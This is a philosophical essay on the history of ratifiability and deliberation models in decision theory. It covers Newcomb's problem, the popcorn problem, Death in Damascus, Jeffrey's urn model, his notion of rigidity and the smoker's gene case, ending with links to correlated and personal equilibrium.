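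Recalculating repeatedly makes the problem worse. Because going is more desirable, the agent becomes more confident of going, which raises the probability of popcorn. Once they think they are more than about 41% likely to go, going also comes out better on Savage's formula. Act and state may end up independent, as Eells said they would, but the probability of popcorn is then about 0.95, so going is worth 9 and staying −4.75. A causal decision theorist with the same initial beliefs would instead grow increasingly confident of staying.

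In 1989 Eells, in *The Popcorn Problem*, denied that this was a counterexample to evidential decision theory or to his account of deliberation. The version with the signal does look weak as a counterexample, because the agent's inclination to go comes from calculating desirabilities, and an agent who realises this has no reason to treat it as a sign that the word is flashing. The probability of popcorn should then stay near 0.02 on either act, so staying is more desirable. But Sobel also suggests a version in which the manager reliably predicts what customers will do and stocks popcorn accordingly. This reply no longer works there, because an inclination to go is evidence of popcorn wherever it comes from.

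Sobel argues that ratifiability fails too. If the agent supposes they have decided to go, they should be nearly sure that there is popcorn. Only something like a stroke would stop them from going, and that would be no evidence about popcorn. Going is therefore ratifiable. If they suppose they have decided to stay, going after all would suggest that the signal had overcome the decision. Going would again be worth about 9, so staying is not ratifiable.

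This objection depends on a slip, just as van Fraassen's does. Sobel has to suppose that the signal could send someone to the lobby intentionally but against a final decision they never revised. In the version with the manager, there is no reason to expect such a slip. If the agent has decided to stay, there is probably no popcorn whatever they do, so staying is ratifiable as well as going, and ratificationism permits the wrong act along with the right one.

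Sobel (1991), in *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*, still held that ideal evidential and causal agents would choose differently in some problems where no act is dominant. He added that they would sometimes hope for different things when someone else was choosing, or when no choice was being made.

### The moment of choice

A more general hope behind both devices was that evidential and causal decision theory would agree by the time the agent acts. Skyrms proves that if the probabilities of states conditional on acts change continuously, no coherent account of deliberation can guarantee this agreement for every agent.

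The proof uses the infallible Nice Demon, with rewards of 1 for Act 1 and 2 for Act 2. The agent gives probability 0 to the demon being wrong and cannot coherently raise that probability while deliberating. If they did, a bettor could buy from them, for nothing, a bet that pays $1 if the demon is wrong, then sell it back for a sure profit once its price had risen. Act 1 therefore has desirability 1 and Act 2 has desirability 2 until the moment of choice. (At that moment one act gets probability 0 and its desirability is undefined, which is why Skyrms looks at the limit.) The Savage expected utilities of Acts 1 and 2 are 1 and 0 if the agent settles on Act 1, and 0 and 2 if the agent settles on Act 2, so they never match the desirabilities.

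The practical conflict arises only if the agent settles on Act 1. Act 1 then has the better expected effects, but Act 2 is still more desirable. Skyrms allows that a defender might try to argue that suitably rational agents would not start with beliefs that favour Act 1, such as being 90% sure that the demon predicted it.

Self-knowledge does lead to the right answer in Newcomb's problem, however, because agents who know that they will maximise Savage expected utility, and know how they would break ties, are already certain that they will perform a ratifiable act. Skyrms calls this the ratifiability lemma, and proves it for agents who will receive one of finitely many pieces of information before they choose. If an act is best given one piece of information and also best given another, it is best given that one or the other is true. When agents learn that they will perform an act, they learn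 only that they will receive one of the pieces of information that would lead them to it. So any act they might perform is best on the supposition that they will perform it. They might get this information from outside or just by thinking.

In Newcomb's problem only taking both boxes is ratifiable, so an agent like this is certain from the start that they will take both. Taking one box has probability 0, so its desirability is undefined and Jeffrey's formula can't favour it. Sufficient self-knowledge therefore removes the conflict, which is part of what Eells wanted. But the lemma assumes that the agent maximises Savage expected utility and knows it, so it does not show that someone who starts by maximising desirability would ever come to take both boxes.

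### Huttegger and Khan on deliberation

Huttegger tries to show that. In Skyrms's model, the act stops being evidence only as agents become certain of what they will do. Huttegger thinks Eells's idea does not require this certainty, since people can learn about their own attitudes while they are still undecided. In Huttegger's model, the probability of the million given taking one box and its probability given taking two move towards each other throughout deliberation, whichever act the agent is leaning towards. Reflection doesn't stop when the two acts are equally desirable, because the act may still provide evidence which the agent has not yet explained.

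Suppose the probabilities start at 0.99 and 0.01 and each round of reflection halves the difference. At first the agent leans towards taking one box. After ten rounds the difference is below 0.001, so taking both boxes is more desirable and the agent starts to shift towards taking both. Huttegger shows that deliberation ends in two-boxing from any starting point at which the agent is undecided, whatever the exact speeds.

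The result depends on the difference shrinking almost to zero, and Huttegger accepts that it may not. The predictor may know more about how agents decide than the agents can discover by introspection, in which case they could end up taking one box. Huttegger says that such agents do not act "with integrity", because something other than their beliefs, desires and decision rule influences their choices. He regards agents who act with integrity as the natural subject of decision theory, and answers Lewis that a comparison of two theories should use the best version of each. That is a fair way to compare theories, but it leaves Lewis's partly rational agent without advice.

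Khan applies the model to Death in Damascus, a case of Allan Gibbard and William Harper's. Death, a reliable predictor, has an appointment tomorrow with someone now in Damascus, in whichever city he expects them to be. They can stay or flee to Aleppo. Survival is worth 10 and fleeing costs 1:

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

Neither act is ratifiable, because Death is probably waiting wherever the agent decides to be. Let a be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that the agent stays, and b the probability that he is there given that the agent flees. Staying has desirability 10a and fleeing 9 − 10b, so they are equal when a + b = 0.9. The agent should stay if the sum is greater and flee if it is smaller.

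The verdict here depends on the sum of the two conditional probabilities, whereas in Newcomb's problem it depends on their difference, which reflection reduces. Khan argues that a and b most plausibly converge by each moving the same distance towards their average, which leaves the sum unchanged. If Death is 99% reliable, a starts at 0.01 and b at 0.99. They meet at 0.5, where staying is worth 5 and fleeing 4, so the agent stays. If the sum had started just below 0.9, the agent would have fled. Deliberation therefore makes the act and the state independent without changing the choice.

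A causal decision theorist who deliberates as Joyce recommends ends up undecided, at the point where the two acts are equally good. Khan says the probability of fleeing is 0.474 there, although 99% reliability gives about 0.449. Huttegger's agent could reach the same point through deliberation only if a and b converged less directly, and at just the right speed relative to the agent's changing inclinations. Khan thinks such an agreement would look forced.

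## How and why Jeffrey gave ratifiability up

Jeffrey also built models of deliberation, but only after concluding that ratifiability could not handle every Newcomb problem. By 1983 he accepted that the rule fails in some cases, though he still held that Newcomb problems are decisions and that taking both boxes is right. Years later he came to deny that Newcomb problems are decisions.

### Second thoughts in 1983

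Jeffrey endorsed ratifiability in "The Logic of Decision Defended", his 1981 paper in *Synthese*. According to Sobel, he then thought that it solved Newcomb problems, but had changed his mind by the time he was finishing the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. In the book's front matter, Jeffrey says that the new rule gives the right solutions in "many (alas! not all)" of the bothersome cases. Sobel suspects that he added the words in brackets at the last minute.

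Jeffrey changed his mind because of van Fraassen's counterexample, in which the two prisoners' slips tend to coincide. He states the doctrine of ratificationism on page 19 and describes the counterexample on page 20. It left him without a rule that could explain why the prisoner should confess.

Jeffrey left the book in circulation. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a corrected paperback of the second edition from 1990, and he later referred readers to page 20 of it for the cases where ratifiability "proved to break down". Joyce goes further in the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, writing that criticism of the screening-off assumption forced Jeffrey to repudiate ratificationism as a solution to Newcomb problems. Both descriptions are fair. Jeffrey gave up the claim that the rule works in general, but for another decade he kept looking for a better version of the idea behind it.

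### The urn model

Under the 1983 rule, agents suppose they have made a final decision. In *How to Probabilize a Newcomb Problem* (1988), Jeffrey instead considered how their probabilities change as they approach a decision. ("Probabilizing" is his word for judging by degrees, such as giving odds of 7:3 on rain instead of believing or disbelieving that it will rain.) Skyrms cites the paper for a plausible model in which desirability and Savage expected utility come to agree as the agent nears the moment of choice.

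In the online chapter *Decision*, Jeffrey describes such a model and refers to the 1988 paper for it. An urn contains tickets marked "1" and "2" in an unknown proportion. The predictor draws a ticket and forecasts that the agent will take that many boxes. The agent draws independently from the same urn and takes the number of boxes on the ticket. The urn stands for whatever about the agent leads to both the prediction and the choice. If the agent knew the proportion, the agent's own draw would be no evidence about the predictor's. Because the agent does not know it, drawing a "2" suggests that such tickets are common, and so that the predictor probably drew one too.

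Let x be the proportion of "2" tickets. At first the agent regards every value of x from 0 to 1 as equally likely. As deliberation goes on, the agent's opinion shifts towards one end of the range. Jeffrey represents a shift towards two boxes by giving x the probability density (t + 1)xᵗ, where t measures how long the agent has been deliberating. Integrating over x gives:

P(two boxes) = (t + 1)/(t + 2)

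P(million | one box) = 2/(t + 3)

P(million | two boxes) = 1/(t + 3)

(For the probability of taking two boxes, the chapter prints (t + 1)/(t + 3), apparently by mistake. That is the probability that both tickets are marked "2".)

The probability of the million is therefore 1/(t + 3) higher if the agent takes one box than if the agent takes both. At the start the difference is 1/3, and taking one box is worth about $666,667, against $334,333 for taking both. When t reaches 997, the difference is exactly 0.001, the threshold at which the two acts are equally desirable, and each is worth $2,000. After that, taking both boxes is more desirable. Jeffrey notes that if t counts thousandths of a minute, the agent comes to prefer two boxes after a minute's thought.

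Ratifiability works in Newcomb's problem because the act ends up providing almost no further evidence, and this result has the same explanation. In the model, the agent doesn't have to imagine deciding on one act and performing another, so van Fraassen's problem about slips does not arise.

But the agent's opinion can also shift towards one box. The difference is again 1/(t + 3), so at t = 997 the two acts are again equally desirable, at $999,000 each. Beyond that point the agent prefers to take both boxes, despite being more than 99.9% sure of taking only one. Because the ticket determines what the agent does, the model explains why someone might come to prefer two boxes but not how that preference could lead them to take two.

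Jeffrey also considers an urn whose tickets are all alike, so that the agent and the predictor are certain to draw the same number. The act then makes a difference of 1 to the probability of the million throughout deliberation, and taking one box remains more desirable until the moment of choice. Jeffrey found this degree of certainty "very hard to swallow as a real possibility". His doubt is reasonable for real predictors, but it leaves him without an answer for an agent certain that the predictor is infallible.

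### Rigidity

In *Probability Kinematics and Causality* (1993), Jeffrey asked a more basic question, which was what in a person's probabilities shows that they take one thing to promote another, rather than to be its effect or to share a cause with it. He hoped to explain causal judgment in terms of probability, so that decision theory could respect causal judgments without taking causation as a basic notion.

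Correlation can't supply the answer because it is symmetrical. If studying makes passing an exam more probable, then passing makes it more probable that the student studied. Following Frank Arntzenius, Jeffrey suggests looking at how the probabilities change. When the probability of the cause changes, the probabilities of the effect given the cause and given its absence stay the same. He calls this "rigidity", by analogy with the rigid rods in a machine, which transmit motion without distorting it.

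Suppose the probability of passing is 0.8 if the student studies and 0.2 otherwise. If the student is as likely to study as not, the probability that they studied, given that they pass, is 0.8. If the student becomes 90% likely to study, that probability rises to about 0.97, while the 0.8 and 0.2 probabilities of passing stay the same. The student's probabilities are therefore rigid from studying to passing, but not from passing to studying.

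Jeffrey thought that deliberation normally changes the agent's probabilities for the acts, which in turn changes the probabilities of the states, but leaves the probabilities of states conditional on acts the same. An act's desirability depends only on these conditional probabilities and the values of the outcomes, so it stays the same too. The agent can therefore simply choose the act with the greatest desirability, as Jeffrey had recommended in 1965.

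In the urn model the probabilities conditional on the acts are not rigid. The probability that the agent gets the million, given that she takes one box, falls from 2/3 to 0.002 as she becomes more confident of taking both. The probabilities of each act and each prediction, given the proportion of tickets in the urn, do stay constant. This proportion represents a hidden common cause of the act and the prediction, which Jeffrey calls a "deep state" or, informally, "the sort of person I am". In ordinary decisions the agent can ignore deep states because they affect the outcome only by affecting the act, but in a Newcomb problem they also affect the outcome directly.

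### The smoker

Jeffrey applied the same analysis to Fisher's hypothesis that a gene disposes people both to smoke and to develop cancer. In his example, 90% of smokers with the bad form of the gene will continue to smoke and 20% will get cancer. Of those with the good form, 50% will continue and 1% will get cancer. Given either form of the gene, continuing makes no difference to the risk. A smoker who accepts all this gives the bad form a probability of 0.3. The following values reproduce the differences in desirability that Jeffrey reports:

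| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 1 |
| Quit | 95 | 0 |

The probability that this smoker will continue is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62. The probability of continuing and getting cancer is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0575. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a probability of cancer of about 0.093 if the smoker continues. The same calculation gives 0.025 if the smoker quits. Continuing therefore has a desirability of about 90.8, and quitting has a desirability of about 92.6, which is 1.8 higher.

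Jeffrey then asks what the smoker would prefer after finding out which form of the gene they have:

| | Bad form | Good form |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of continuing | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Desirability of continuing | 80.2 | 99.01 |
| Desirability of quitting | 76 | 94.05 |

Continuing to smoke is better by 4.2 for a smoker who knows they have the bad form of the gene, and by 4.96 for one who knows they have the good form. The smoker can therefore see that they would prefer to continue either way, without knowing how likely the bad form is. Here supposed news about the gene, rather than a supposed decision, screens off smoking from cancer.

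Jeffrey also concluded from the first row of the table that the gene has already committed this smoker to a gamble. A deliberation that ends in a decision should leave the agent almost certain what they will do, but learning about the gene would leave the smoker either 90% or 50% likely to continue. They don't know which odds they face, and their problem is to discover how their mind is already made up. Jeffrey had repeatedly "quit" himself, so he found it easy to believe in someone who was not free to choose either outcome.

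Jeffrey still thought the smoker would be foolish to try to quit, but he meant only that continuing is the outcome to hope for from either gamble. He also saw much to be said for preferring quitting, as the better news, precisely because neither outcome is an option. These judgments are compatible because the first concerns a smoker who knows about the gene and the second a smoker who does not. Neither can guide this smoker's choice, because Jeffrey thought there was no decision left to make.

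### Are Newcomb problems decisions?

Jeffrey's more general argument is that Newcomb problems provide too much information about the agent's own choice. Let A be taking both boxes and B the predictor's having foreseen this. Let p be P(B | A), p′ be P(B | not-A) and q be P(A | B). The probability of A and B together is both P(A) × p and P(B) × q, and the probability of B without A is both P(not-A) × p′ and P(B) × (1 − q). Dividing one equation by the other gives the odds on taking both boxes:

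P(A)/P(not-A) = qp′/((1 − q)p)

If p and q are both 0.9 and p′ is 0.1, the odds between the two acts are 1:1. If q is 0.99 instead, they are 11:1. People become more confident of one act as they make up their minds, but an agent who holds all three numbers fixed can't coherently do so. In an ordinary decision problem, p and p′ are given, and q can change as the agent becomes surer what to do.

This argument works only if the story fixes q, as Jeffrey acknowledges. Saying that the predictor foresees 99% of each kind of choice fixes p and p′ but not q. His account of rigidity provides an argument that does not depend on q. If p and p′ stay constant while the agent deliberates, then by Jeffrey's standard the agent is treating the choice as promoting the prediction, although the predictor has already made it. If p and p′ vary, the agent's probabilities are changing because the agent, like the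 smoker, is gaining self-knowledge, and this is not deciding. Jeffrey compared Newcomb problems to M. C. Escher's picture of a staircase that always goes up yet returns to where it began, in which each step makes sense but the whole could not exist.

Jeffrey treated the prisoner's dilemma the same way. Douglas Hofstadter had argued in 1983 that prisoners who know they reason alike should both stay silent, much as two bright children doing the same sum can expect to get the same answer. Jeffrey replied that the probability that the other prisoner makes the same choice changes as one prisoner becomes more or less confident of her own choice. In 1983 he had concluded that she should confess, but he no longer did. He now said that her problem was ignorance of what was moving her, not indecision about which act to choose.

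This change is hard to date exactly. In the notes to the online chapter, Jeffrey says that his papers of 1988 and 1993 recast ratifiability but still treated Newcomb problems as decisions. The 1993 paper he means is *Probability Kinematics and Causality*. He published another article that year, "Causality in the Logic of Decision", in *Philosophical Topics*, but the chapter's reference list omits it. When Joyce later criticised Jeffrey for denying that Newcomb problems are decisions, the only post-1983 works by Jeffrey he cited were this article and Jeffrey's last book, which suggests that the denial may go back to 1993. In any case, Jeffrey made the denial roughly ten years after he admitted that ratifiability fails in some cases, and it does not follow from that admission.

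Jeffrey was still finishing *Subjective Probability* (2004) when he died in 2002. In it, he again denied that Newcomb problems are genuine decisions. If he was right, they are not counterexamples to his original rule, which then needs neither ratifiability nor causal notions. Among the causal theories, he still preferred the one Skyrms proposed in 1980, but he thought that genuine decisions did not require it.

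Joyce replies that deliberating agents are free to believe what they like about their own acts. An agent's beliefs about what she will do are closely tied to the immediate causes of her doing it. By deciding to take both boxes, she creates evidence that she will take them, and this can outweigh the evidence from past correlations. Suppose the formula gives her odds of 1:1 before she deliberates. If she decides on both boxes and becomes 99% sure she will take them, she can keep p at 0.9 and p′ at 0.1 and let q rise to about 0.999. Joyce concludes that Newcomb problems are real decisions and do refute evidential decision theory.

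Jeffrey could answer that this agent, by keeping p and p′ fixed, is treating her choice as a cause of the prediction. But she might keep them fixed only because she trusts the predictor's record, while knowing that the prediction came first. Rigidity would then be a poor test of causal belief. Joyce's reply is especially convincing for the boxes, since Jeffrey grants that people can surely take one or both as they choose. It is less convincing for smokers who have often failed to quit, because their decisions are weak evidence of what they will do, though even they can decide whether to try again.

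### Ratifiability after Jeffrey

Many causal decision theorists adopted ratifiability after Jeffrey had stopped relying on it. Harper defined it using counterfactual conditionals, and Skyrms notes that this definition is equivalent to his own if the conditionals have suitable truth conditions. In a causal theory, ratifiability only rules out choices that agents would want to reverse on learning they were going to make them. Armendt grants that the notion is interesting but denies that causal decision theory needs it to avoid counterexamples.

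Ratifiability has a more secure place in game theory, where theorists look for equilibria, combinations of choices from which no player has reason to depart. In 1987 Robert Aumann argued that if it is common knowledge that all the players are rational, they must be in a "correlated equilibrium", in which each player acts on private information and nobody would gain by departing from the act it leads them to. Drivers obeying a traffic light are the usual example, since a driver who sees green expects the cross traffic to stop. Skyrms points out that Aumann's argument depends on ratifiability, although Aumann did not single out the concept and was not in contact with the philosophers who discussed it. By the ratifiability lemma, players with enough self-knowledge are certain to perform ratifiable acts, so none would want to switch after learning privately which act they were going to perform.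 If they also have the same initial probabilities and already know what they will do, they are in a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's act is best given what the others do. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin reintroduced the idea for single agents in 2006, under the name "personal equilibrium".
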